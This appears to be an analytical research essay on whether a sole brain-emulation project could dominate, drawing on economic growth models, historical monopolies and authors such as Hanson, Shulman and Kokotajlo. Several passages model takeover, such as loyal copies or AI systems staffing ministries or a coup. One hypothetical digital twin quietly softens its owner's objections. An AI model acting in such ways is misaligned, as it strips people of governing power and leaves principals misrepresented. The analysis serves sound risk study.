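The Dutch company ASML makes the only machines that can mass-produce chips using extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light. The machines print the finest circuitry on advanced chips. Chipmakers began using them for mass production around 2019, after ASML and its suppliers had spent decades developing them.

China is trying to catch up with ASML. TechRepublic's *Inside China's ‘Manhattan Project’* (2025) reports that a laboratory in Shenzhen completed a prototype in early 2025. According to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (2026), more than 3,000 researchers work on the programme. The prototype can produce the required light but, as of summer 2026, had not exposed a wafer, the silicon disc from which factories cut chips. One Chinese group's light source reaches around 100 watts, compared with roughly 600 in ASML's production machines.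 The Chinese government wants working chips by 2028, though people involved consider 2030 more realistic.

If the forecasts are right, ASML's lead will have lasted at least 11 years, more than twice the longest lag in Bostrom's table, despite a large state programme to catch up. An EUV machine has about 100,000 parts from 5,000 suppliers, so a rival would need much more than the drawings to build one. A brain-scanning industry with the same kind of supply chain could be just as hard to copy.

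But ASML has little freedom to use its position. US-led export controls stop it from selling China its EUV machines or its best immersion DUV machines, an older type, as Toby Sterling of Reuters reports in *China's chip tool push shows ASML caught in US-China squeeze* (2026). China's share of its system sales fell from 41% in 2024 to 33% in 2025, and the company expects about 20% in 2026. A bill in the US Congress would also ban it from servicing some of the machines it has already sold to China.

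The controls also encourage competition. A Chinese state company plans to make five immersion machines in 2026 and 20 in 2027. That is far fewer than the 131 ASML shipped in 2025, but Chinese chipmakers may accept worse machines if the alternative is a supplier that Washington can cut off. Sanne van der Lugt, a researcher quoted by Sterling, says the controls "successfully created a business case for Chinese lithography".

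ASML could hurt its own society by refusing to service its machines, which would gradually reduce the supply of chips, but it couldn't govern anyone that way. A sole emulation project could use its technology in more ways within its own society, though it would probably need chips made on ASML's machines.

### What is a lead worth?

The value of a lead depends on how much the leader can grow before its rival starts. If two projects follow the same path and the second starts L years after the first, the first will be larger by a factor of:

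advantage = 2^(L/T)

By Hanson's figures, the world economy doubles about every 15 years. If two rival economies both grew at that rate, a four-year lead, about as long as the American atomic monopoly, would make the leader's economy only 1.2 times as large as its rival's. If emulation economies doubled every month, a one-year lead would allow 12 doublings and make the leader's economy 4,096 times as large as its rival's.

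| Lead | Doubling every 15 years | Doubling every year | Doubling every month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.004 | 1.06 | 2 |
| 1 year | 1.05 | 2 | 4,096 |
| 4 years | 1.2 | 16 | about 280 trillion |

The last figure is impossible, and so is monthly doubling for four years. If energy use grew in step with the economy, 13 doublings from today's level would take about as much power as the Earth receives in sunlight.

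The formula also compares only two projects that start at the same size. To dominate the world, a project would have to outgrow everyone else, including governments that never ran an emulation. The reading group considered an estimate that a team with a $1 billion budget would need to become 10,000 times more productive to outcompete the rest of the world. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, said that even a 10,000-fold increase would give it only a modest share of world output, and that a thousandfold increase would leave it smaller than the world's militaries.

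An emulation project with a budget of $100 billion would start at about a thousandth the size of the world economy. It would need ten doublings to match the rest of the world, which would take ten months if it doubled every month. At today's economic growth rate, with one doubling every 15 years, it would take 150 years, even if nobody else grew.

One member of the reading group argued that a project could dominate with much less than half the world's output if it concentrated on the right things, and that it might also steal what it needed. Christiano replied that a rich firm was more likely to have its assets seized by force than to rob the rest of the world successfully.

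### Why expect doubling in weeks?

Citing Hanson, Shulman writes that standard economic models suggest an emulation economy could double every few weeks or less. The main reason is that an employer could buy another computer, load an emulation of a trained worker onto it and spend the profit on more computers. A country can't quickly expand its human workforce by investing more, because it takes about 20 years to raise and educate a worker.

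Hanson also argues from history. By his estimates, the human economy doubled about every 250,000 years when people hunted and gathered, every 900 years after they began farming, and every 15 years after the Industrial Revolution. Growth sped up by a factor of roughly 280 the first time and 60 the second. Another jump in that range would cut the doubling time to between about three weeks and three months.

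The historical argument is weak because it rests on only two earlier jumps, the figures for prehistoric economies are very rough, and it doesn't show that emulation would cause the next jump. The argument about labour is better, but it depends on what an emulation costs and earns.

Suppose an owner spends every dollar of profit on hardware for more emulations. The number of emulations then doubles in:

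T = 0.69 × (price of hardware) / (yearly profit per emulation)

An emulation that needed 10^18 operations per second would use about $30 million of chips at today's prices. For the number of emulations to double every month, each would have to make a profit of $250 million a year. At 10^15 operations per second, the bottom of the range, the hardware would cost $30,000 and the necessary profit would be $250,000 a year. An emulation of a good lawyer or engineer, working without sleep, might earn that at first. But for the doubling to continue, profits would have to hold up as more copies competed for the same work, or hardware prices would have to fall as quickly as profits did.

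Factories could be a bigger problem. For computing capacity to double every month, chipmakers would have to install as much new capacity in one month as already exists in the world, and then twice as much the next month. Emulated engineers might design chips quickly, but a chip factory currently takes years to build, and faster design wouldn't shorten physical steps such as waiting for concrete to set. Hanson's rate would require nearly every stage of production to speed up, from mining to power generation.

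A project could expand quickly for a short time without new factories if a lot of suitable hardware already existed. Bostrom expects growth based on unused hardware to be much faster than growth that requires construction. In Sandberg's scenarios where the available computing far exceeds what emulation needs, the first project could run billions of copies almost at once, and a lead of a month might be enough. But this would be a single jump, and it could happen only if emulating a brain took far less computing than the 10^18 estimate.

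The size of the leader's advantage depends almost entirely on how fast its economy is assumed to grow. With Bostrom's median lag of 20 months, the leader would get a tenfold advantage only if its economy doubled every six months or faster, and a six-month doubling time is 30 times today's rate.

Shulman argues that growth this fast could give one nation most of the world's economic and military power if other countries banned emulations willing to accept deletion. Other governments might drop their bans to avoid falling behind. He also expects groups of loyal copies to work together better and be more willing to take enormous losses.

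In *Shulman On Superorgs*, Hanson disputes that last step. Organisations can enforce shared values in a team or firm, but they have always done this much less well across a nation. People with identical values can also coordinate badly. And if a group keeps one central copy and deletes the short-lived ones, it loses much of what the deleted copies learned, because there may be no easy way to merge their minds. Hanson thinks Shulman has shown at most that emulation would make organisations somewhat larger, not that one would take over the world. His objection does not address the growth argument, which he largely supplied.

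### Could one project pull ahead if change is gradual?

Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts AI development, argued in 2019 that a lead in AI might be enough to conquer the world. He thought a country 30 years ahead of all others during the Industrial Revolution could have done so. He assumed that AI would resemble the Industrial Revolution but move 10 to 100 times faster, so a lead of between four months and three years might be enough. Technology companies often have leads that long.

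*Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (2021) withdrew a key step in the original argument, which had confused being ahead in ideas with being ahead in time. Suppose the leader has 90 ideas that its rival lacks. If the rival finds 30 ideas a year, it is three years behind. If everyone starts finding ideas ten times faster, the same 90 ideas give a lead of less than four months, and the leader would need 900 to stay three years ahead.

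A project that kept every discovery secret would preserve its lead in time over a rival but not lengthen it. Kokotajlo compares this to two identical cars joining a motorway three seconds apart. The distance between them grows as they accelerate, but the second car is still three seconds behind. If most new ideas come from public research, which helps both projects, the lead in time shrinks.

A leader's advantage depends on the ratio of its lead to the doubling time. A three-year lead with a 15-year doubling time gives a 1.15-fold advantage. If everything moves ten times faster, so that the doubling time falls to 18 months and the lead to 3.6 months, the advantage is still 1.15-fold. Faster growth helps the leader only if its lead shrinks by a smaller factor than the doubling time.

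One reader replied that spying and leaks depend on people, so they might not speed up as much as research does, which would make secrets easier to keep. Kokotajlo agreed that this would help but was unsure whether it would help enough. He still thought a decisive advantage was probably more likely in this transition than in earlier ones, and that a company doing 30% of the important research at the start of a transition lasting several years would probably have a large enough lead to gain one.

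In Bostrom's example, a short lead is enough because progress speeds up partway through. An AI project takes nine months to go from human-level ability to the point where its system does most of the work of improving itself, then only three more months to become vastly superhuman. When the leader finished, a rival six months behind would still be three months away from having a system that did most of the work of improving itself.

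Emulation could follow a similar course if emulated engineers were good at improving emulation. Before the first success, a project would depend heavily on public neuroscience, which its rivals could also read. Afterwards, it could put hundreds of copies of its best engineer to work on faster software and keep the results to itself, so its lead would be less likely to shrink. But the copies would be no cleverer than the engineer, so the effect would be weaker than with Bostrom's superhuman AI.

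### What would be new about a sole emulation project?

| Monopoly | How long it lasted | Whose cooperation it needed | Use against the holder's own society |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic bomb | 4 years | Soldiers, scientists and plant workers | Mass killing, but not government |
| East India Company | About a century as a ruler | Indian soldiers, lenders and Parliament | Bribery |
| Bell | 17 years of patents, then 70 as the dominant company | About a million employees | Surveillance and disconnection |
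| ASML's EUV machines | Since about 2019 | Thousands of suppliers and several governments | Restricting the supply of chips |
| Sole emulation project | Perhaps months to a few years | Chip, power and data-centre workers, and its templates | Staffing a government or police force |

Much of what a sole emulation project might do has happened before. The East India Company shows that a private firm can acquire an army and tax millions of people, especially where the state is weak and the firm can find allies. ASML shows that a technical lead can persist even when military rivals want to end it. Governments restrained all three companies while they were still rich and useful. A government that noticed an emulation project early enough could probably restrain it too.

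Unlike past monopolies, a sole emulation project might be able to replace its emulated staff with earlier versions of themselves, or make many copies of a loyal worker. The East India Company couldn't replace the 85 men at Meerut with versions who had never heard the rumour about the cartridges, and Bell couldn't copy a loyal engineer 350,000 times when its staff went on strike. The project's computers would still depend on people outside it. The project could also use its emulations to improve the emulation technology, whereas Bell needed people to install and improve its telephones.

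Fast growth would be new as well, but a group doesn't need it to seize power in one country. Christiano accepted that a major state might pull far enough ahead technologically to win a war easily, but doubted that a company could. Kokotajlo answered that small groups often gain control of large ones, and he imagined a company taking over the US government rather than fighting it. Having an economy 1.2 times as large as the nearest rival's isn't enough to conquer the world, but a few hundred loyal copies in the right ministries might be enough to take over a government that already has an army.

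## Would competition, theft or open publication break a monopoly?

Competition, theft or open publication could each end a monopoly on emulation, but power might stay concentrated afterwards. Rival firms could all hire copies of the same few people. The most likely thief is a government or company with its own data centres. Published software would mostly help organisations that could already afford to scan brains.

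### Hanson's market

In 1994 Hanson described an economy in which no single party controls emulation. Many investors lend uploads the money to make copies, and families of copies compete for work. The number of workers then grows as fast as factories can build hardware. Wages fall until hardly any capable upload thinks another copy is worth making, or until a copy can no longer pay for its own computer. Hanson expects wages to settle nearer the second limit, because the uploads who accept the lowest wages would make the most copies, and investors would seek them out as the most likely to repay their loans.

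If an emulation needs 10^18 operations per second, its hardware and electricity cost roughly $750 an hour, so emulations would undercut a few top lawyers and executives but hardly anyone else. If it needs only 10^15, wages could fall to about 75 cents an hour, too little for most people to live on.

Hanson suggests that everyone else protect themselves by owning part of the economy that replaces them. Total wealth should rise even as wages fall, so people who held shares in the firms that lend to uploads could stop working and still get richer. This works only if most people hold roughly the same mix of assets and a large part of uploads' wages goes to repaying loans. To discourage default, lenders could refuse to lend to any upload whose copies had deliberately defaulted, or lend to a whole family of copies at once.

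Suppose a household earns $50,000 a year from work and owns $100,000 of shares that pay 5%. If its wages vanish, the shares must pay 11 times as much to keep its income the same. A household with the same wages and $1 million of shares needs the payments only to double, and one with no shares gets nothing. Hanson suggests letting people exchange part of their future wages for shares in mutual funds, but they would have to do it early, because nobody would pay much for a lawyer's future wages once uploaded lawyers looked likely. He admits that some people would fail to prepare and then ask politicians for help. In that case he would rather tax uploads and their copies than ban them.

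In *The Hanson-Hughes Debate on "The Crack of a Future Dawn"* (Hanson and Hughes, 2007), the bioethicist James Hughes said that he owned mutual funds but still felt that unaccountable elites were deciding his future. He wanted a guaranteed basic income, limits on copying, and labour laws for uploads, such as a rule that each must keep 30% of its computing time for itself. Hanson replied that any law that raised uploads' wages a lot would prevent most of them from existing, and that the more it raised wages, the more tempting it would be to evade. He also said that his scenario fits both high and low concentration of ownership, and that he did not predict which would occur.

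Hanson assumes a market with many lenders, so his analysis can't show that a monopoly would give way to one. Shares would also protect people's income better than their freedom. Someone with a few shares in an emulation company has no say in how it uses its copies, and a group that had taken over the government could cancel the shares.

Concentrated ownership might also bring more power than it does now, as Peter Eckersley, then chief computer scientist at the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, argued in Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Peter Eckersley, May 27, 2015* (2015). Today, a billionaire who leads badly will probably build a bad organisation, however much he spends. An emulation whose copies shared its goals would need far less management, so a thousand times the money might buy a thousand times the capacity.

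### Would competition produce superorganisms?

Shulman starts from the same falling wages and asks who could survive on them. Suppose a superorganism gets 50% more work out of each machine than an ordinary emulation does, roughly the gain from replacing a worker with a fresh copy every hour. It can afford to bid up a machine's hourly rent to the amount one of its members earns in an hour. An ordinary emulation would earn only two-thirds of that rent, so it couldn't afford the machine. An emulation that owned its machine could stay, but it would make more money by leasing the machine to the superorganism than by working.

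Superorganisms might also be better at profiting from research. If a family of copies spent a fortune training a better engineer, and each new engineer copied herself whenever it was profitable, the copies would drive down their own wages and the family might never recover its costs. An ordinary company would need patents or copyright to prevent this. Shulman expects the temptation to make pirate copies to be greater than for any existing software, because businesses spend much more on labour than on software. Members of a superorganism could instead agree not to make too many copies.

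Shulman thinks superorganisms could come to dominate an unregulated market this way, and could then dominate a state by filling its army and police force with tested copies.

Hanson answered in *Shulman On Superorgs* that property rights, contracts and trade would provide most of the same gains more cheaply. An emulation could agree before being copied that the copy would start with certain resources and stop running when it could no longer pay its way. He compared this to farming, in which people long faced starvation if they couldn't get enough food from their land, and more efficient farmers often displaced them without anyone having to share a competitor's values. Emulations would need property rights anyway to stop other families from robbing or enslaving them, and applying the same rules within a family would cost little extra.

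He also argues that evolution has already made people good at working in loyal teams, so pushing them further towards total loyalty would probably weaken another trait, such as mental agility. He accepts that many workers in one trade might be copies of a single highly trained emulation, and that this would help them coordinate a little better.

| Question | Shulman | Hanson |
|---|---|---|
| Why would copies accept deletion? | They share the group's aims | They agreed to the terms before copying |
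| How costly is it to keep values the same? | Cheap, with tests and frequent replacement | Costly, especially in large groups whose members do different work |
| How far would such groups grow? | They could dominate a market, then a state | Perhaps somewhat larger than today's organisations |

Hanson's argument is stronger for ordinary business. Shulman's clearest reason for a group to keep growing is that it can spread the cost of training over more copies. That might explain why one family dominates engineering, but not why it would govern a country. But Hanson's contracts need a court that can overrule the people who sign them. If an emulation project had filled the courts and police with its own copies, nobody independent would be left to enforce a contract against it.

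A would-be ruler also needs less agreement among copies than Shulman's superorganism has. One commenter under Hanson's post pointed out that members could disagree about almost everything as long as each put obeying one command hierarchy above its own life. Armies already try to train people to do this, and an operator could keep only the copies for whom the training worked.

Monopolies could form even in the market Hanson describes. He expected some families to centralise their decisions about copying to control prices, and his forecast of falling wages depends on there being too many willing uploads for them to conspire. If only three people had been scanned, the owners of those scans could keep the price of emulated labour high with a single agreement.

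### Does delay help whoever comes first?

Hanson argued in 1994 that delaying uploading for political reasons would probably increase inequality. Computers would get cheaper during the delay, so the first uploads could run faster and make more copies. They could then fill most jobs before anyone else was ready to compete. He also expected a delayed transition to be more sudden, which would increase the risk of war, so he preferred to speed up the research.

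Eckersley and Sandberg (2014) reached a similar conclusion in *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?* They argued that emulation looks safer if it arrives sooner, because slower computers would make its effects more gradual. Suppose a project's budget would buy one emulation at human speed today. If the price of computing halved every two years, the same budget would buy about a thousand twenty years from now, and rivals would have much less time to react. Feygin and colleagues likewise want the research to happen while limited computing power can still act as a brake.

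But delay increases the advantage of the first people scanned only if computers improve faster than scanners do. At the earlier estimates of $86 billion for a human scan and $30 million for each emulation's chips, one scan costs as much as about 2,900 copies. If chips became a thousand times cheaper and the price of scanning stayed the same, one scan would cost as much as about 2.9 million copies, and competing with the owners of existing scans would be very hard. If scanning also became a thousand times cheaper, the ratio would still be about 2,900, but a scan would cost $86 million, which many more organisations could afford.

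The effect of a delay therefore depends on which research is delayed. A ban on emulating humans that still allowed mouse research might let cheaper scanners spread before anyone used them on people. A ban on all brain mapping would do what Hanson feared, since computer companies would carry on with their work. Hughes wanted governments to slow a sudden transition because he considered it dangerous and undemocratic. A slower transition would also give them time to write rules, which Hanson's comparison of costs leaves out.

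### Why the order of inventions matters

Eckersley and Sandberg conclude that the danger depends on which parts of the technology mature first. They think it may be safer to scan brains before neuroscientists fully understand them, because more emulations could then start at once. They are less sure of this than of their preference for an early start, and say it depends more on the scenario.

This is probably because having scans of many people would make it harder for copies of any one of them to dominate. Sandberg's model of the same three technologies helps show how this would affect a monopoly.

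| Last to mature | The first emulations | Who could compete |
|---|---|---|
| Computers | Few and expensive, after a long warning | Rivals with scans and software, who would have time to catch up |
| Scanning | Potentially many copies of very few people | Anyone who could make or steal a scan |
| Neuroscience | Potentially many copies of everyone already scanned | Anyone with stored scans who learned how to run them |

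If neuroscience matures after scanning and computing, competition would depend on who held the scans. A thousand different owners with one scan each could become rivals soon after the necessary rules became public, but if one company held all thousand scans, it would have the most varied workforce in the world.

### What happens after someone steals a mind?

Eckersley and Sandberg also connect the danger to computer security. They consider emulation comparatively safe if owners can keep others from using their processors, but more likely to destabilise relations between states if processor time is easy to steal. One of their scenarios is called "The Attacker Always Wins", according to *Link; Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?*, a forum discussion of their paper.

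Suppose the only emulation project is staffed by copies of an engineer named Ruth. A departing administrator takes a saved state of Ruth, and the software that runs it, to a foreign government. The government has a large data centre, so it is running its own copies of Ruth within weeks, which ends the monopoly.

If computers are generally secure, the damage is limited. The foreign government must buy or rent a machine for every copy, at about $30 million each. It can't reach the copies that the project already runs, and other thieves can't easily steal Ruth from the government. The two operators might then compete for customers or agree to share the market.

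Even so, the first project has a serious problem. The government can now try thousands of lies, bribes and threats on its own copy of Ruth until something works, then use the same approach on every copy in the project's offices. The project could switch to copies of other people if it had scanned any.

If attackers usually win, criminals then steal Ruth from the foreign government, and other governments steal her from the criminals. Some of these thieves also hijack machines to run her on. Each operator has reason to fear that someone will corrupt or delete its emulations, so it may strike first. Eckersley warned in the 2015 conversation that contests between groups of emulations could create this incentive and escalate in unexpected ways.

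A thief would find it hard to hijack enough machines to run a stolen emulation such as Ruth. At 10^18 operations per second, she needs about a thousand AI chips for the arithmetic. If her whole 2-petabyte map had to sit in the chips' own memory, at 80 gigabytes per chip, she would need 25,000. Home computers wouldn't be much use, because messages between them often take ten milliseconds or more, while neurons exchange signals in about one. The thief would therefore have to take over much of a data centre without its owner noticing. If emulation turned out to need far less computing and memory, this protection would disappear.

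Nobody knows whether the computers running emulations would be secure. Eckersley and Sandberg point to some arguments that computers can be. Eckersley said in 2015 that engineers could build systems that keep data encrypted at every stage, but that nobody did because such systems are less convenient. As an example of fast improvement, he said that the share of email providers that encrypted messages between their servers rose from about a third to two-thirds in the year after Edward Snowden leaked details of American surveillance. But that encryption protects messages in transit, while an emulation is exposed whenever it runs, and cloud companies usually decrypt data to process it.

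Ruth loses in either case. The first project can't cancel a stolen copy of her the way a company can replace a stolen password. Even if it deleted every copy it had, the foreign government would still have her. A court could order a thief to erase her, but it would be hard to prove that no copy remained. If the new operator tortured her or made her work on weapons, the end of the monopoly would have made her life worse.

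### What could a project publish?

Eckersley and Sandberg think publishing emulation technology would make it safer if the computers that run emulations are secure, and possibly more dangerous if they are not. They lean towards thinking that security is achievable, so they tentatively recommend open scientific methods and open-source software.

The theft of Ruth helps explain why security would make this difference. According to *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?*, even a perfect scan is useless without a working model to run it, and vice versa. If the software were secret, someone who stole only Ruth's scan would have no way to run it. Publishing the software would remove that obstacle. Where scans are well protected, publishing it would mainly help honest competitors who had their own scans.

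| Part of the technology | Could others share it? | Effect on a monopoly |
|---|---|---|
| Software and methods | Yes, almost for free | Ends the advantage of secret knowledge |
| Fly and mouse data | Yes, though storage is expensive | Lets others test the software and work out missing rules |
| Scanning plants | Only by taking turns | Owners still choose who is scanned |
| Data centres | Only by dividing their capacity | Owners still choose which copies run |
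| Personal scans | Technically, but at great risk to the person | Ends exclusive control of that person |

Publishing animal data seems to offer the best balance of benefit and risk. A fly's connectome gives nobody power over a person, and Eon's demonstration showed how much a small company can build from public work. To be useful, the data would have to include recordings of living brains as well as maps. Zanichelli and colleagues describe emulation as a test that shows researchers which measurements to improve next, so a project that published its successes but not its failed emulations would keep a useful advantage.

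Open publication would do much less to spread control of the physical equipment. Even with free software, a competitor would need billions of dollars' worth of microscopes. Several governments and large companies could pay that, so publication might replace one owner with five or ten. That would be a real improvement for customers and for emulations looking for a better operator, but it would do little for citizens whose own government was one of the owners. Loosening control of the equipment would take other measures, such as laws that keep its owners separate.

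Open publication could keep several projects close together until one of them produces the first human emulation. The leader could then stop publishing its improvements, leaving its competitors with only the last public version. A promise to publish would be most useful if the project couldn't withdraw it after succeeding.

*A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* raises a different objection, that AI developers could use what researchers learned from partial emulations to build dangerous AI before anyone had emulated a whole person. If so, the danger would come partly from the methods and animal data that otherwise seem safest to release. The essay accepts that a closed project might be worthwhile if another group had already discovered the dangerous algorithms, because there would be little left to reveal.

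Personal scans are the clearest case for secrecy. If the first project published Ruth's scan and its software, it would immediately lose its monopoly on her. Anyone with enough computers could then copy, question or torture her, and she could never take the scan back.

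## What changes if advanced AI arrives first?

If AI that can do nearly all paid work arrives before brain emulation, a monopoly on emulation would probably add little to anyone's power. The AI's owners would already have workers they could copy and control, and they would be best placed to build emulation next. The main exception is a world that bans advanced AI and relies on emulated people instead, because the ban could lead to a single emulation project.

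### What experts expect

In *Futures with Digital Minds*, Caviola and Saad (2025) surveyed 67 people in February and March 2025 about digital minds, meaning computer systems capable of subjective experience. The group included 18 digital-minds researchers, 18 specialists in AI research or policy, 7 professional forecasters, 20 philosophers, cognitive scientists and other academics, and 4 people who claimed no particular expertise. The median respondent gave a 20% chance that someone would create a digital mind by 2030, 50% by 2050 and 65% by 2100.

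Respondents thought brain simulations were more likely than machine learning systems to be capable of experience in principle (median 88% against 70%), but few expected brain simulations to come first. They gave machine learning a median 50% chance of producing the first digital mind and brain simulation 15%, including simulations of animals. They gave only a 27.5% chance that any digital mind would arrive before AI that matches people at almost all economically valuable tasks.

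Caviola and Saad did not ask respondents when human emulation would arrive, so the reasons for expecting it late come from written comments. Respondents cited past brain-simulation projects that missed their goals, the difficulty of scanning, and investors' preference for AI. Some thought AI might speed up emulation, and one suggested that emulation could come first only if governments coordinated a moratorium on AI. The sample probably overrepresents people who take digital minds seriously, so general scepticism about digital minds is unlikely to explain the low forecast for brain simulation.

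Max Schons led the 2025 survey of the emulation field. In an Asimov Press essay, he guesses that if work on small brains succeeds, a first human emulation could arrive by the late 2040s and cost tens of billions of dollars, though it could easily take 20 to 50 years longer.

### How much could AI speed up emulation?

In one cubic-millimetre sample of human brain, experts spent more than 3.5 hours correcting the computer's tracing of each neuron. At that rate, proofreading a whole human brain would take 300 billion hours, or a year's work for 150 million people, but sufficiently good AI could do all of it.

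Scanning a brain would still take physical work. Preparing the tissue takes at least several weeks, and each microscope can photograph only a limited amount in a day. If 16,000 fast light microscopes could scan a brain in a year, an owner who wanted the scan in three months would need 64,000.

AI would also have to work out how neurons change as they learn, which probably requires experiments. Neurons grown in a dish take one to three months to mature, and examining one in full detail destroys it. Nobody knows how many of these measurements a project would need, but a million might cost $100 million, and a hundred million might cost $5–10 billion.

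| Step, with very capable AI | Rough time |
|---|---|
| Learn the rules from cultured neurons | 3–12 months |
| Scan a mouse, emulate it and check the result | 2–4 months |
| Scan a human brain and reconstruct it | 2–4 months |

Each step depends on the one before, so my guess for the total is roughly 7 to 20 months, assuming about $10 billion of equipment and no serious failures. A project might also want to test the process on a monkey first, since the scan would kill the person. The AI's owners would therefore probably have a year or more to use their AI workforce before the first emulated person existed.

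### What would an AI owner want with copied people?

An emulation would cost far more to run than a large AI model. Holding all its synapses in fast memory, along with the information it needs to learn, might take 10,000 to 40,000 H100 chips, compared with roughly 5,000 for the arithmetic alone. At 20,000 chips and $2 per chip per hour, one emulation would cost $40,000 an hour. The same chips could run 1,250 to 2,500 copies of a large AI model that needs 8 to 16 chips. Even if future models needed 100 chips each, the owner could run 200 AI officers on the chips needed for one emulated colonel.

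The colonel might not be especially fast either. A detailed brain model has to update every neuron about ten thousand times per simulated second, and its chips must stay synchronized. With current connections between chips, these requirements might limit the colonel to about five times human speed.

An AI company's leaders could staff a coup with AI systems loyal to them, without scanning anyone. Copied people would still be useful where a particular person mattered. A dictator might want an emulation of himself as his heir, or the secrets in a dead rival's brain. An owner who didn't trust his AI systems might want copies of a loyal deputy to supervise them.

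But the copies might be less reliable than the deputy. Antidepressants, sleep loss and small genetic differences can all affect people's mood or memory, so a slightly wrong rule for how synapses change could alter an emulation's personality over weeks. Engineers can also test and inspect an AI system more easily than they could the first emulations, though that doesn't guarantee the AI's loyalty.

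If the owners of advanced AI still wanted emulation, they would already have the chips, the tracing software and an AI that could work out the rules by which neurons learn. Without such an AI, those rules look like the hardest part of emulation for a rival to duplicate. A company that had one might catch up in months with a neuroscience company that had spent 20 years on them. The owners would still need microscopes, but a few billion dollars' worth would be a modest purchase for a company that already owned several huge data centres.

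Caviola and Saad also asked respondents who would make digital minds, assuming that the first was a machine learning system created by 2040. In the median forecasts for the first decade, companies would make 65% of digital minds, governments 15% and universities 5%. The United States would account for 40% of production and China for 30%. These forecasts suggest who would own the machines that emulation needs, although they aren't about emulation itself. If five companies had comparable AI, several could probably build emulation within a year or two of one another, but if only one company had AI that advanced, it would probably get emulation too.

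### Holding AI back for emulated researchers

Some people concerned about AI safety would prefer that brain emulation arrive first. Governments would hold back advanced AI while emulated humans worked out how to make it safe. These emulated researchers would start with human values, and the best of them could be copied many times. Emulations could also do some of the work people want advanced AI to do, which might make a ban easier to maintain.

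*Digital people could make AI safer* concedes that digital people seem a long way off, while AI could arrive soon. *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?*, a discussion that includes Sandberg, examines one proposal for reaching emulation sooner.

Suppose a ban on advanced AI has a 5% chance of collapsing each year. It would have about a 36% chance (0.95^20) of lasting the 20 years that brain emulation might need without much help from AI. If governments waited to impose the ban until AI could cut the work to 20 months, it would have about a 92% chance of lasting long enough, but someone would already own very powerful AI by then.

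A ban would also have to cover the computers that emulations run on, because a building with 20,000 chips looks much the same from outside whether it is running an emulation or training an AI system. The enforcers would have to forbid both or license particular sites for emulation. They would want few licensed sites, since each would be another place to cheat and a possible source of leaks, and the simplest choice would be a single closely guarded project.

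That project would have a legal monopoly, government protection, and possibly a huge supply of chips that AI companies could no longer use. One forecast put the world's stock of AI chips at the equivalent of 40 million H100s by the end of 2026, which would be enough to run 2,000 emulations at 20,000 chips each. Nobody else could legally counter them with an advanced AI workforce. If emulations also took over the jobs that AI would have done, much of the economy would come to depend on the licensed project.

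Bradley and Saad's story about Emma begins similarly, with governments pausing AI. OpenMind, which has already emulated flies, mice and rhesus monkeys, then starts on humans. Some people in the story find this reassuring because humanity has a mostly non-catastrophic record of teaching human brains human values. But those brains never had an operator who could copy them or erase their memories.

The best reply is that anyone who could enforce a worldwide ban could also supervise the project they licensed. A coalition of governments enforcing the ban would already have inspectors and a count of the world's chips. It could require templates from several countries and stop chip deliveries if the project broke its terms.

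This could work if the coalition's members distrusted one another enough to check one another carefully. If one government enforced the ban, it would be supervising its own monopoly. Supervision would also have to continue after the research succeeded, because the emulated researchers might by then know how to build advanced AI. Whoever controlled them when the ban ended would have a head start.

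### Would emulation research speed up AI?

Some opponents argue that emulation research is harmful by default, because researchers must learn to emulate parts of a brain before they can emulate a whole one. Years before the first emulated person, a project might have accurate models of single neurons, patches of cortex and mouse brains. AI developers could take whatever made those models good at learning, scale it up and train it for their own purposes. Flourish, a company with a reported $500 million in funding, is already looking for the brain's "core algorithm". On this view, research that solves between 5% and 95% of the problem makes dangerous AI more likely, and most projects that make progress will stop within that range.

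Missing data would make this worse. Zanichelli and colleagues note that a neuron's structure alone doesn't determine many of its settings, so modellers could use machine learning to find whatever settings make the model perform best. The resulting model might be more capable without being more like the person scanned. It might pass for her for 30 seconds but learn in ways no human does over the following days.

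In *Connectomics seems great from an AI x-risk perspective*, Byrnes (2023) supports mapping brains, though he agrees that trying to emulate a brain would probably produce brain-like AI first. He expects wiring maps to reveal little about how the cortex learns and more about innate drives, which might help people design AI with good motives. Opponents answer that publishing a complete map would still make partial emulations easier to build.

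Other critics say that AI companies are advancing so fast without neuroscience that leaks would hardly matter. Opponents of emulation have a good reply, which is that emulated people would be much help in controlling AI only if they could do something it can't, and someone might extract that ability from an unfinished emulation first. But this assumes the ability would still work in a partial model, which nobody has shown. The argument is also weaker against emulating people for other reasons, such as preserving them after death.

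Another critic thinks the argument understates the danger, because complete success could also be harmful. Emulated people who made themselves much more intelligent would have enormous power over everyone else, and history gives little reason to expect them to use it well.

Leaks from partial emulations would mostly help companies that already had large data centres, so open research could strengthen the owners of AI long before it gave anyone an emulated worker. Byrnes allows that emulation could come first if a giant, perfectly secret project had unlimited time before any other advanced AI arrived. But such secrecy would also be dangerous, because outsiders would have almost no chance of noticing if someone took control of the project.

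### Imitations that need no scan

An owner of advanced AI might be able to build something that behaves like a particular person without scanning her brain. Bonagiri and colleagues define a cognitive digital twin as a model of a particular person's thinking, updated from data about her, that predicts what she would do or acts in her name. They stress that the twin represents the person but is not her.

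In one hypothetical case, a designer called Maya has a digital twin trained on her emails, meetings, calendar and voice. It answers messages and attends minor meetings for her, but it also accepts deadlines she would have questioned and softens objections she would have stated plainly. In another, a clinic tests treatments on a model of a patient before giving them to him. A ruler could similarly test bribes and threats on a model of a judge.

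| | Imitation trained on records | Emulation |
|---|---|---|
| What the owner needs | Emails, recordings and other data | A scanned brain and software to run it |
| What happens to the person | She may never know | With present methods, the scan requires her death |
| Private knowledge | Only what the data reveal | Probably everything she remembered |
| Response to an illegitimate order | Depends on how it was trained | Her own, unless someone edits her |

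Imitations could give their owner influence cheaply and on a large scale. Bonagiri and colleagues warn that a firm with thousands of such proxies could use them to negotiate, lobby, hire and discipline staff. They are most concerned about proxies that have both the authority to make commitments and the freedom to act without instructions.

An imitation would be much worse at supplying rare expertise. A model trained on a chip designer's emails might sound like her but be unable to design a chip. If the underlying AI could already design chips, imitating her would add little except her name and manner.

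Even an emulation might not match the original. Brown, an MIT researcher quoted by the university's McGovern Institute, says there is no scientific consensus on how close is "good enough", and warns that people could give up their agency to a digital model that isn't really them. Imitations pose this risk sooner because they need no breakthrough in neuroscience.

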